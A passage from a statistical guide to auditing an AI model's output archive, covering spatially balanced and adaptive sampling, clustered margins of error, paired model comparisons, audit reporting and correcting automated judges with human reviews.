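A pilot of 40 outputs with one or two failures is far too small for this check. An auditor without an earlier audit could use an automated judge's verdicts on the whole archive, but the judge's mistakes may cluster too. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), automated and human labels agreed on 80.0% of responses. If a judge consistently mislabels responses to one kind of prompt, neighbouring outputs will receive the same verdict more often than they would under human review.

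### The local pivotal method

Grafström, Lundström and Schelin published the *local pivotal method* in 2012. It makes neighbouring outputs compete for places in the sample. Olofsson, Grafström and Lundström (2023), in *Enhancing Precision with the Local Pivotal Method*, describe the steps:

1. Give every output its inclusion probability, here 1/60.
2. Pick an undecided output at random and find its nearest undecided neighbour.
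3. Move probability from one to the other until one of them reaches 0 (out of the sample) or 1 (in the sample).
4. Repeat until every output is in or out.

Chance decides which output gains in step 3. If the two probabilities are u and v, the rule is:

- If u + v is less than 1, one output drops to 0 and the other rises to u + v. The first output is the one that rises with probability u/(u + v).
- If u + v is 1 or more, one output rises to 1 and the other keeps u + v − 1. The first output is the one that reaches 1 with probability (1 − v)/(2 − u − v).

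At the start, two neighbours each have an inclusion probability of 1/60, so a fair coin decides which drops out and which continues with 1/30. Later, two outputs might have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. These sum to 1.2, so one output enters the sample and the other continues with 0.2. The 0.7 output enters with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Its average probability after this step is 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.7, the same as before. Every step preserves these averages, so each output still has a 1 in 60 chance overall.

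An output enters the sample once it has accumulated the selection probability of about 60 outputs. Most of that probability comes from its neighbours, which are then unlikely to enter as well. If the distance is zero within a family and large between families, probability moves only among the 60 outputs of each family, and exactly one of them enters. The method is then equivalent to drawing one random output from each family, with a standard error of 0.87 points in the running example. If failures have only family membership in common, an embedding that separates the families imperfectly should give a standard error between 0.87 points and the 0.97 points of simple random sampling.

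Spreading the sample can help less when the outcome is rare, even if position fully determines it. Olofsson and colleagues tested the local pivotal method with samples of 100 points. When they estimated the average of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the method cut the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.028 to 0.004. For a quantity that is zero in 99.9% of cases, the standard deviation fell only from 11.1 to 10.6, because most samples contained no cases above zero however well they were spread. Drawing more points where the rare values lie, and weighting them to compensate, lowered it to 0.61, and spreading those points as well lowered it to 0.15. The local pivotal method accepts unequal inclusion probabilities, so an auditor can combine it with a risk score.

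The method can also spread families instead of outputs. In *Optimal two-stage spatial sampling design for estimating critical parameters of SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Alleva, Arbia and colleagues (2023) propose choosing districts spread across a territory, then drawing people at random within each chosen district. Similarly, an auditor with time to start on only 100 families could assign each family the average position of its prompts, choose 100 families spread across the archive, and draw outputs at random within each.

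Piersimoni and Benedetti (2017) warn in *Fast Selection of Spatially Balanced Samples* that the computing needed for algorithms based on all pairwise distances grows at least with the square of the number of units. The running example has 288 million pairs, but a log of ten million outputs has about 50 trillion. Olofsson and colleagues found that, when sampling from a continuous distribution, a random set 100 times as large as the final sample gave most of the benefit. An auditor could therefore draw 40,000 outputs at random from a huge log and spread the 400 reviews over those.

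Like a systematic sample, the final sample doesn't provide an unbiased estimate of its own error. Greene and Dasgupta explain that some neighbours can never be sampled together, so the usual variance formula leaves out the differences between them.

### Other spread designs and a measure of spread

*Generalized random tessellation stratified sampling* (GRTS), which Stevens and Olsen described in 2004, divides a map into smaller and smaller cells until each is expected to contain less than one selected unit. It then puts the cells in a random order that keeps neighbours close together and takes a systematic sample along that order.

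*Balanced acceptance sampling* uses the Halton sequence, a series of points that keeps filling the largest gaps. In one dimension it begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8. *Optimal Sampling Design Under Logistical Constraints with Mixed Integer Programming* (Okasaki, Tóth and Berdahl, 2023) states that the method works in any number of dimensions and handles similarity between neighbours about as well as GRTS does.

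These methods need the whole archive in advance. *Sequential Spatially Balanced Sampling* (Jauslin, Panahbehagh and Tillé, 2022) adapts the idea to units that arrive one by one, which would suit a model in daily use. The software keeps a pool of recent units, and selecting one makes the units closest to it less likely to be selected. It cannot account for a similar unit that arrives later.

To measure how evenly a sample is spread, the auditor assigns every output in the archive to the nearest reviewed output. The outputs assigned to reviewed output i form its *Voronoi cell*. If bᵢ is the sum of the inclusion probabilities in that cell, the measure is

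B = (1/n) × Σ (bᵢ − 1)²

With equal chances of 1 in 60, a cell of 60 outputs has a bᵢ of 1 and a cell of 90 has 1.5. B is zero when every cell has exactly 60. Tillé and Wilhelm report averages for 1,000 samples of 50 points from a square grid of 1,600:

| Design | Average B |
|---|---|
| Simple random | 0.31 |
| Stratified, two points per stratum | 0.10 |
| GRTS | 0.10 |
| Local pivotal method | 0.06 |
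| Systematic grid | 0.05 |

The measure also works for variables other than location. *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2026) uses it this way to compare the local pivotal method with newer designs.

The auditor can calculate B before anyone reviews an output, but must not keep redrawing the sample until B looks good. Tillé and Wilhelm cite Legg and Yu's finding that rejecting samples this way favours units near the centre. In an archive, the unusual prompts are the ones far from the centre, so their true chances of selection would be lower than the auditor thinks.

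### Spacing and the size of a cluster

Ecologists have compared these designs on simulated populations and on field counts of three plant species. When individuals clustered, systematic designs in the simulations had up to 80% lower variance than simple random sampling, and spatially balanced designs had up to 60% lower variance. For the real plants, the reductions were up to 75% and 60%. Precision was always highest when the average distance between sampling units equalled the diameter of the clusters.

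In an archive, a cluster could be a group of similar prompts that trigger the same fault. Its diameter is the distance between its two least similar prompts, and the spacing is the distance between neighbouring reviewed outputs. Counting outputs is easier than comparing these distances. With 400 reviews for 24,000 outputs, one output in 60 is reviewed, so a fault that affects one family of 60 will get about one review, and a fault that affects 600 similar prompts will get about ten. If a fault affects only six similar prompts, the sample will usually miss it, however evenly the reviews are spread.

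The auditor can use the neighbour check to roughly estimate a cluster's diameter, by looking at outputs further and further from each failure until they fail no more often than random outputs do. Two outputs in the same cluster are at most one diameter apart, so the higher failure rate should disappear at about that distance.

Auditors shouldn't expect variance reductions of 60% or 80%. A field plot, like one of McGarvey and colleagues' transects, provides more information than a single review. Distances in an embedding also don't mean the same thing everywhere. A small step between two medical questions may change the risk more than a large step between two cooking questions.

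### Too many dimensions and the wrong kind of similarity

A map has two dimensions, but an embedding often has hundreds. If 24,000 points are scattered over a square, a point's nearest neighbour is on average less than 1% as far away as a typical point. If the points instead have 768 unrelated coordinates, the nearest neighbour is about 90% as far away as a typical point, so being nearest means little. Real embeddings are less extreme because their coordinates are related, but the problem doesn't disappear. Designs that divide the space into cells run into it quickly, since halving each of nine dimensions gives 512 cells, more than the auditor has reviews.

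The usual remedy is to reduce the embedding to a few dimensions that preserve most of the variation between texts. But these dimensions, like embedding clusters, may have little to do with failure. Requests for the safe dose and the lethal dose of a medicine can differ by one word. Conversely, a model might fail whenever a prompt asks it to play a character, and those prompts may be spread across every topic.

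Closeness between responses can also mislead. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) tested spatial reasoning by having text-only language models produce pictures. In an embedding of the pictures, repeated attempts at the same prompt formed tight clusters. Some models' clusters were tighter than others', but mostly because those models used less randomness, not because they were more reliable.

An auditor can add variables more closely linked to failure, such as a risk score or whether the model refused, and repeat the neighbour check. People can also judge the clusters, as in *ProbeLLM* (2026), a system that searches for failures and groups them by embedding. They pick the intruder from a set of five and rate how coherent each cluster is. This tests whether a group of failures makes sense to a reader, but not whether spreading a random sample over the embedding would improve the estimate of the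 failure rate.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* samples five responses per prompt, then uses embeddings and other features to predict which prompts will produce failures when more responses are sampled. Neither work draws a spatially balanced sample of outputs and compares the estimate with a full human count, so we can only infer by analogy that model outputs would show the gains found in field surveys. Researchers could test this on any archive that people have already judged in full by drawing thousands of samples with each design and comparing the errors.

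### Reviewing the neighbours of each failure

When reviewers find a failure, they want to look at similar outputs. *Adaptive cluster sampling*, which Thompson introduced in 1990, makes this part of the sampling design. The auditor first draws a random sample. Whenever an output meets a set condition, such as breaking the standard, reviewers also read all its neighbours. They do the same for each neighbour that meets the condition, and continue until they find no more outputs that meet it.

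The connected outputs that meet the condition form a *network*. *Better understanding of the multivariate hypergeometric distribution* (2021) explains that starting from any member must lead to the whole network. So if one output counts as a neighbour of another, the reverse must also be true. Defining neighbours as outputs within a fixed distance of each other ensures this. Defining them as an output's ten nearest may not, because an isolated output's nearest neighbour can be closer to many others.

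Suppose an archive has 100 outputs, and reviewers score the harm in each from 0 to 10. Four neighbouring outputs score 10, 6, 2 and 2, and the other 96 score 0, so the true average is 0.2. The auditor draws ten outputs at random, and one of them scores 2. Reviewers then read the other three members of its network and two harmless outputs at its edge. They have now read 15 outputs with a total score of 20.

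The plain average of these scores is 20/15, or 1.33, almost seven times the true value. A different draw might have missed the network and given 0, but the mean of the plain average over all possible draws is still too high, at 0.48, because one hit brings in the entire network.

Thompson's correction replaces the score of each output in the initial sample with the average score of its network, then averages over that sample only. The network's average is 5, so the estimate is 5/10 = 0.5. This estimate is the same whichever member the auditor draws, whereas averaging the initial sample's original scores would give anything from 0.2 to 1.0. An initial sample contains 0.4 members of the network on average, so the estimate averages 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is the true value. Its standard error is 0.30, compared with 0.33 for a simple random sample with the same average number of reviews (11.6).

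But this correction doesn't help if reviewers only record failure or no failure. Every member of a network of failures scores 1, so the network's average is also 1 and the estimate is just the failure rate in the initial sample. *Estimation of relative efficiency of adaptive cluster vs traditional sampling designs* (2013), a study of shark arrivals, explains more generally that the method is more precise than simple random sampling when values vary enough *within* networks.

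Another formula weights each network by its chance of being found. In the running example, suppose reviewers follow the 400 initial reviews by reading the rest of every family in which they found a failure, which takes about 840 more reviews. If 69 families have 14 failures each, this formula lowers the standard error from 0.97 to 0.92 points. Reviewing 840 more random outputs instead would lower it to 0.54.

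#### A comparison on simulated fish

Mier and Picquelle (2008), in *Estimating abundance of spatially aggregated populations*, compared adaptive cluster sampling with five other designs. They simulated 100 populations of young walleye pollock, an Alaskan fish, using patterns from nine real surveys. Half were very patchy and the rest less so. They drew 100 samples from each population with each design, keeping the sample sizes about equal.

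For both kinds of population, the adaptive design estimated the average density more accurately than simple random sampling but less accurately than systematic sampling. Mier and Picquelle preferred stratified systematic sampling if accurate earlier information is available for drawing the strata, and plain systematic sampling otherwise. These fish were patchy but not rare, so the ranking might differ for rare failures.

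The size of an adaptive sample is also hard to control, since a single large network can use up the budget. Mier and Picquelle stopped adding neighbours after two rounds, left gaps between the added sampling points, and ended the adaptive part once they needed the remaining budget to cover the rest of the area. Cutting a network short introduces bias, although in their case the average was at most 1.4% too low. An auditor with a fixed number of reviewer hours would have the same problem and would also need to choose the neighbour distance in advance. The search would stop immediately if the distance were too short, and a single failure could add much of the archive to the sample if it were too long.

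### A random core and a separate follow-up list

A simpler plan separates estimation from diagnosis. The auditor draws a random sample, the *core*, and uses only that to estimate the failure rate. Reviewers then work through a *follow-up list* of outputs similar to the failures in the core to find out what causes those failures and how far the problem extends.

In the running example, a random core of 300 reviews gives a standard error of 1.12 percentage points, compared with 0.97 for 400 reviews. The core contains about 12 failures on average. If the 100 follow-up reviews go to other outputs from the same families as those failures, they should find about 22 more, compared with about four in 100 random reviews. Pooling the two sets would give a failure rate of 34 in 400, or 8.5%, more than twice the true 4%. The auditor should therefore record which list each output came from, and finish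 the core even if the follow-up list looks more urgent.

The follow-up list doesn't need known inclusion probabilities, so reviewers can follow any lead. They can read a failure's nearest neighbours in an embedding, search for a phrase that occurs in several failures, or change one word of a prompt and run it again. They can stop once they understand the fault.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, give similar advice to developers who review traces, the records of what an AI system did. They list clustering, extreme values, automated classifiers and user complaints as ways to choose traces, and recommend including some random ones in every batch to catch problems the other methods miss. In one workflow they describe, a coding agent clusters the traces and picks examples from each cluster. As people label these examples, the agent looks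 for similar cases and for different failures. The advice comes from practice, and they don't report testing how many more failures it finds. They warn that clustering results depend on the features and settings, and that classifiers are biased towards the problems they already detect.

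## Estimating the failure rate and its margin of error

Once reviewers have marked each sampled output as a failure or not, the auditor has to turn the marks into a rate and a margin of error. The formulas depend on how the auditor drew the sample:

| How the auditor drew the sample | Estimate of the failure rate | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs at random from the whole archive | Failures ÷ reviews | Which outputs |
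| The same share of every family | Failures ÷ reviews | Which outputs within each family |
| Families by size, then the same number from each | Failures ÷ reviews | Which families |
| Families with equal chances, then the same share of each | Failures ÷ reviews (a ratio estimate) | Which families |
| Outputs with unequal chances | Weights of the failures ÷ weights of all reviews | Depends on the design, and on any very large weights |

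The fourth row is a *ratio estimate* because both numbers depend on the draw. If the auditor happens to draw large families, reviewers read more outputs. (A systematic sample also uses failures divided by reviews, but its margin of error needs one of the approximations described earlier.)

### A small data set by hand

Suppose an archive has 7,200 outputs in 60 families of different sizes. The auditor draws six families with equal probability and reads a tenth of the outputs in each.

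| Family | Reviews | Failures | Failures expected at 10% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| E | 12 | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| F | 18 | 1 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Total | 60 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 |

The ratio estimate is 6/60, or 10%. The auditor could also use the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Every output had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so the six failures represent 600 in the archive, or 8.3% of its 7,200 outputs. The two estimates differ because the sampled families were small by chance, so the 60 reviews represent only 6,000 of the 7,200 outputs.

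The ratio estimate corrects for this. If every output in the archive were a failure, it would give 100%, while the other method would give 83%. The ratio estimate has a slight bias, but this shrinks as the number of families grows. When failures are rare, the two methods are about equally precise. The plain average of the six family rates, 8.1%, estimates a different quantity, the average rate over families.

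The last column of the table leads to the standard error. If *a* is the number of families drawn,

standard error = √[a/(a − 1) × Σ(difference)²] / reviews

The squared differences add up to 10, so the standard error is √(1.2 × 10)/60, or 5.8 percentage points. Treating the 60 reviews as independent would give 3.9 points. The design effect is the square of the ratio of these two standard errors, about 2.2, so the effective sample size is 60/2.2, or about 27.

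If outputs have unequal weights, the auditor multiplies each output's deviation from the estimated rate by its weight before adding up the deviations in each family, and divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of reviews.

### Miller's clustered standard error

Miller writes the same idea as a correction to the usual standard error, SE:

clustered standard error = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

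Here n is the number of reviews, s is an output's score (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different outputs from the same family. At a failure rate of 10%, a pair of failures adds 0.81 to the sum, a pair of good outputs adds 0.01, and a mixed pair subtracts 0.09. The standard error therefore rises when failures occur together in families. If outputs in a family are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the standard error is close to the usual one.

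This formula gives 5.3 points for the six families. That is lower than 5.8 because the formula leaves out the factor a/(a − 1), which matters only when there are few families.

This correction produced the ratios given earlier for three public tests. On DROP, it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller concludes that the intervals for reading tests in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, has 600 requests built from 60 originals. It averages ten trials of each request, then reports intervals with and without the correction, so readers can see how much the shared originals affect the margin of error.

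### When not to correct for clustering

The right treatment of clusters depends on how the auditor drew the sample. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie and Athey (2017) explain that if the researcher drew some clusters at random and then some units within them, correcting the standard errors for clustering is justified because the population contains clusters that the sample doesn't.

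Suppose the 24,000 outputs came from only 40 templates, with 600 outputs each, and the auditor reads ten outputs from every template. For a claim about this archive, no template is missing. The templates are strata, and the variance is

variance = Σ (Nₕ/N)² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × sₕ²/nₕ

where Nₕ is the size of family h, nₕ is the number of reviews in it and sₕ² is the variance of their scores. With a true failure rate of 4% and ρ = 0.2, the standard error is 0.87 points. The clustered formula would give about 1.64 points, nearly twice as much, because it allows for unseen templates that don't exist in this archive.

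For a claim about new templates of the same kind, 1.64 is the right figure, because differences between templates count as error again. The same 400 reviews can support both claims, but each claim needs its own interval.

Simple random sampling from the whole archive doesn't need the correction either. Anglin simulated this by drawing 1,200 texts at random from large collections, which gave about 2.6 texts per author. Ordinary intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time across a range of ρ values.

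### Why a few families are not enough

In the data set above, the sum of squared differences is 10, and family E accounts for 7.84 of it. If the auditor had drawn only the other five families, the estimate would be 2 failures in 48 reviews, or 4.2%, and the standard error would fall from 5.8 to 1.9 points. A sample that misses the bad families therefore underestimates both the failure rate and its margin of error. Samples with many families usually include enough bad ones to avoid this.

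*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) simulated 10,000 responses in clusters of about 3 to 100, so there were always at least 100 clusters. The 95% confidence intervals that allowed for clustering contained the true value 95% of the time. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), such intervals contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time when there were few labelled clusters.

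In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using the usual formulas on any small test. The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer et al. simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing 100 true accuracies and generating 200 data sets of each size for each accuracy. Even with 100 independent questions, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width.

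Another simulation grouped questions into tasks. Each task had its own accuracy, which varied around the model's overall accuracy, with the amount of variation chosen at random. With small samples, neither the usual interval nor Miller's clustered version reached the intended coverage. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which work well for small independent samples, also failed because they ignore the grouping. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

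#### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian method starts with a *prior*, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone sees the data. For clustered questions, the method of Bowyer and colleagues has three steps:

1. Draw many pairs of values from the prior, each with an overall rate and a number d that controls how alike the families are.
2. Weight each pair by how likely it makes the observed number of failures in each family, using the beta-binomial model.
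3. Draw pairs again in proportion to these weights, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the overall rates.

The result is a *credible interval*, which has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the prior and the model are right. The method did well in the simulation partly because the data came from the model and prior it assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues tried priors that didn't match, coverage was generally still at least as high as with the usual formulas.

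The prior matters more in an audit of rare failures, because the data may not outweigh its assumptions. In this model, ρ = 1/(1 + d), and the prior for d gives only a 2% chance that ρ is below 0.2 and a 50% chance that it is above 0.59. Under the prior for the overall rate, 90% is at least as plausible as 4%. The auditor should choose a prior that fits earlier audits, record it before reviewing starts, and show how the interval changes under another reasonable prior.

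### Corrections for small samples

Anglin tests a simpler repair that keeps the Wilson interval but gives it a smaller sample size. The auditor calculates the effective sample size as usual, then multiplies it by

(1.96 / t)²

where t is the multiplier from Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of families. For six families, t is 2.57, and for 40 it is 2.02. The more uncertain the variance estimate is, the larger t gets. With the adjusted sample size n\*, the estimated rate p and z = 1.96, the interval is

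[n\*p + z²/2 ± z√(n\*p(1 − p) + z²/4)] / (n\* + z²)

For the six families, the correction reduces the effective sample size from 27 to 15.7, and the interval runs from 2.4% to 33.3%. Extending the estimate by 2.57 standard errors on each side would give −4.8% to 24.8%, which includes negative failure rates and has too low an upper limit. For 16 failures in 400 reviews spread over 40 families, with ρ = 0.2, the corrected Wilson interval is 1.8% to 8.8%. The simpler calculation at the start gave 0.8% to 7.2%.

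Anglin simulated a text classifier that was right 90% of the time, with a ρ of about 0.1 and samples of 5 to 50 authors. With about 30 texts per author, intervals that ignored authorship contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. With 20 authors, correcting for the effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%, and adding the t correction raised it to 94.7%. These figures are for the Agresti-Coull interval, which is closely related to Wilson's. An audit with a 4% failure rate would have fewer failures than these simulations.

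#### Resampling whole families

The *cluster bootstrap* estimates the margin of error by simulating repeated sampling of families. The software draws families from the sample with replacement until it has as many as the original, keeping all the reviews of each one. It recalculates the failure rate, repeats the whole process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

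*MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models cope with misleading context, resamples its 489 groups of questions 10,000 times. It recalculates the rate as a ratio each time, because the number of relevant questions changes with the groups drawn. It includes only models with results from at least 20 groups. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that resamples whole groups in the same way.

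Resampling individual outputs would break up the families and hide the similarity among outputs in the same family, making the intervals too narrow. In Żatuchin's study of whether models name people, described earlier, resampling individual answers gave intervals about a third narrower than resampling whole prompts did.

The cluster bootstrap assumes that the sampled families show roughly how much families vary in general, but six families are too few to show this well. About a third of resamples would leave out family E ((5/6)^6 = 33%), and none could contain a family worse than E. Anglin's version adds an invented family with one failure and one good output, so that a small sample can't look perfectly uniform. This worked well with about three texts per author. With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, its intervals still contained the true value only 91.7% of the time. The *hierarchical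 bootstrap*, which also resamples the texts within each chosen author, raised that to 94.7%.

#### Models of the failure rate

An auditor can estimate how the failure rate depends on language or topic by fitting a regression model that accounts for similarity within families. *Generalized estimating equations* (GEE) estimate average rates under an assumed pattern of similarity, often that all pairs of outputs in a family are equally similar. The standard errors come from the observed differences between families, so they remain valid even if the assumed pattern is wrong, as long as there are many families.

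A *mixed model* gives each family its own tendency to fail and assumes that these tendencies follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale. Keller and colleagues use such models to estimate accuracy and to separate the sources of variation. To get the archive's failure rate from a mixed model, the auditor has to average over the families, because the rate for a typical family is a different quantity. If 331 of 400 families never fail, for example, the typical family has a rate of zero, even though 4% of all outputs are failures.

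Żatuchin fitted a mixed model and used GEE to check its standard errors. On one measure, the AI models named nobody in any of the 600 answers about Poland, so GEE and ordinary logistic regression gave meaningless results. Żatuchin used upper bounds instead. These bounds need the allowance for clustering described earlier, because the 600 answers came from only 30 prompts.

| Method | What it assumes | When it is unreliable |
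|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard error | Many independent families | Few families, or failures in only one or two |
| Wilson interval with adjusted sample size | A reasonable estimate of ρ or of the variance | Too few failures to estimate either |
| Cluster bootstrap | Sampled families vary as much as families in general | Few families, or no failures |
| Beta-binomial model | Family rates follow a beta distribution and don't depend on family size | Most families never fail and the rest fail alike |
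| GEE | Many independent families | Few families, or a group with no failures |
| Mixed model | Family tendencies follow a bell curve | Most families never fail |

### How often intervals contain the true score

Qiu's experiments, which we used earlier to test predictions of precision, also measured interval coverage. The table below gives the results for the samples of 100 mathematics problems. All the intervals were supposed to contain the true score 95% of the time.

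| Templates in the sample | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 51% | 85% |

The intervals that ignored templates were about 13.5 points wide in every row, even though the actual spread of the scores more than tripled. Resampling templates gave much better intervals, but with ten templates they still missed the true score 15% of the time.

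For the SWE-bench software tasks, resampling whole repositories gave coverage of 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With a single repository, every resample is identical, so the interval shrinks to a point. Ignoring the repositories still gave 83% coverage in that case. Qiu notes that other corrections for few clusters, such as the wild cluster bootstrap, also rely on the sampled clusters and can't measure variation that the sample doesn't contain.

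Qiu therefore took ρ from a pilot or earlier results instead of the sample, and widened the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ten templates and ten problems from each, the ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by 2.77 gives 9.4 points, close to the actual spread of 9.2. For scores based on single attempts, widening the interval raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the mathematics problems and to 94% or 95% on the software tasks.

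The correction didn't work for pass@16 (at least one success in 16 attempts). Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. A larger pilot of 24 original questions raised these figures to 88% and 82%. The cause may be the poor estimates of ρ described earlier, or the simple formula may leave out something important. Qiu recommends marking such intervals as uncalibrated. This also makes sense for audits that count a prompt as failed when any response is bad.

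An auditor with only a few families can likewise borrow ρ from earlier audits, but shouldn't assume the same coverage when failures are rare.

### Comparing two models on the same families

Auditors often compare a new model's failure rate with an old one's. If both models answer the same prompts, difficult families tend to raise both rates, and most of that effect cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

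Suppose a second model answers the same 60 prompts from families A to F, and reviewers find 1, 0, 2, 1, 6 and 2 failures. Its failure rate is 20%, compared with 10% for the first model. The difference of 10 points has very different standard errors depending on the method:

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Treat all 120 reviews as independent | 6.5 |
| Combine the two clustered standard errors as if the samples were separate | 9.7 |
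| Analyse the differences within each family | 2.6 |

For the last row, the auditor subtracts the first model's failures from the second's in each family, which gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 1, and applies the earlier formula to these differences. Miller recommends this paired calculation and gives a version for clustered questions. With t = 2.57 for six families, the 95% interval for the difference is 3.4 to 16.6 points. Using the two models' separate standard errors would give an interval of about −15 to 35 points, which includes zero.

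The design effect of a single rate is therefore the wrong correction for a paired comparison, because it adds variation between families, most of which the pairing has removed. The paired formula includes the variation that remains if the second model is much worse on some families than on others. Bowyer and colleagues found that non-Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons were also too narrow in small samples, so six families would still be very few for a real audit.

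In Żatuchin's study, all four models answered the same prompts, so the comparison between models is paired. Żatuchin shuffled the outcomes among the models within each prompt 20,000 times, and none or almost none of the shuffles produced differences as large as the real ones (p < 0.0001). A second within-prompt test found a difference between every pair of models except Grok, which named a person in 38.0% of answers, and Perplexity, which did so in 34.0%. Applying the design effect of 5.90 would have made these comparisons look less precise than they were. The shuffling test covers only these 120 prompts, and generalizing to new prompts also requires accounting for variation in the gap between two models from prompt to prompt.

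Correcting for clustering is essential when comparing different prompts. In nine pairs of prompts with the same meaning, models named a person in 36.7% of answers to the English version and 15.6% of answers to the local one. Treating the 360 answers as independent gives a p-value of 0.0000073, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if language had no effect. After correction for clustering, the p-value is 0.074. Żatuchin also analysed the nine differences directly, randomly reversing their signs, and got a p-value of 0.095. Even with 360 answers, nine pairs of prompts are too few to settle whether language affects how often models name a person.

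When comparing groups of prompts, the auditor should calculate the design effect separately within each group. Otherwise, the difference between the groups counts as variation between families. In one of Żatuchin's comparisons, pooling the groups raised the design effect from 3.83 to 5.35.

Paired analysis requires results for every output. Chandrahas couldn't use it to compare nine models on MMLU because the comparison relied only on their published overall scores. After allowing for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. Some of those three might have been significant in a paired analysis of the answers to individual questions.

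### What the audit report must state

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and the number of clusters next to each score and its standard error. Readers of an audit need a little more to judge the margin of error or recalculate it. For ten reviews in each of 40 families from the running example, the auditor could report:

- Target: the share of failures among the 24,000 outputs in the archive, with equal weight for each output. The estimate is 4%.
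- Units: 400 outputs (single responses), of which 16 failed.
- Families: 40 of the 400 in the archive, grouped by template.
- Reviews per family: ten in each. If the number varies, the report gives the smallest, the largest and the weighted average.
- Selection rule: a simple random sample of families, then of outputs within each, with the random seed and the date of the draw.
- ρ: 0.2, with its source (this sample, a pilot or an earlier audit) and the resulting design effect of 2.8.
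- Weights: equal, because every output had a 1 in 60 chance of selection. If they differ, the report gives their range and the effective sample size.
- Interval method: a 95% Wilson interval of 1.8% to 8.8%, based on an effective sample size of 143 and a t correction for 40 families, without a finite-population correction.

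## Combining human reviewers with automated judges

The margins of error so far come only from outputs that people have read. An automated judge, usually a language model told to mark each output as a failure or not, can cheaply score all 24,000 outputs in the running example. The failure rate it gives for the archive has no sampling error, but the judge makes mistakes, and scoring more outputs doesn't remove them.

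The auditor can measure those mistakes with the random sample that people have reviewed. If 1 stands for a failure and 0 for a good output, then

estimate = judge's rate over the archive + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) over the sample

Suppose the judge flags 1,008 outputs (4.2%), made up of 768 of the 960 real failures and 240 good outputs. In a simple random sample of 400, reviewers find that the judge missed 3 failures and flagged 4 good outputs. The judge therefore overcounted failures by 1 in 400, or 0.25 percentage points, and subtracting this from 4.2% gives an estimated failure rate of 3.95%.

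This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, because the average prediction plus the average prediction error equals the true average (*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, 2026). Researchers have called the method *prediction-powered inference* since 2023, but Mozer's *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) shows that survey statisticians published the same formula in 1976.

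The margin of error depends on how much the human and the judge differ. Mozer gives the variance of the estimate as (1 − n/N) × S²/n, where S² is the variance of the differences. In the example, S² is about 0.018, compared with 0.0384 for the failures. Without the finite-population correction, the standard error falls from 0.98 to 0.67 points. Reaching 0.67 points without the judge would take about 850 reviews.

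A worse judge can increase the error. If it flags the same 768 failures but also 5% of good outputs, the standard error rises to 1.17 points. The auditor can prevent this by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the archive − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best λ is the covariance of the human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts.

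| Judge | Agreement with reviewers | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of failures and 1% of good outputs | 98.2% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Flags 80% of failures and 5% of good outputs | 94.4% | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Never flags anything | 96.0% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The judge that never flags anything agrees with reviewers more often than the judge in the row above, but it contributes no information. With large samples, an estimate that uses the best λ is at least as precise as one from human reviews alone. But the auditor has to estimate λ, here from a sample with about 16 failures. Choi and colleagues cite studies showing that estimating λ from few labels can add substantial uncertainty.

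### What the correction requires

The auditor must finalize the judge before using the sample to correct for its errors. If the auditor adjusts the judge's instructions until they fit the 400 reviewed outputs, the judge will look more accurate on those outputs than it is on the other 23,600. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) studies the dependence that arises when the data used to train a predictor overlap with the data used to correct it. The same version of the judge must also score the whole archive, because providers sometimes update models without notice.

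If outputs have unequal chances of selection, the auditor weights each human-minus-judge difference by the inverse of its inclusion probability, as for failures.

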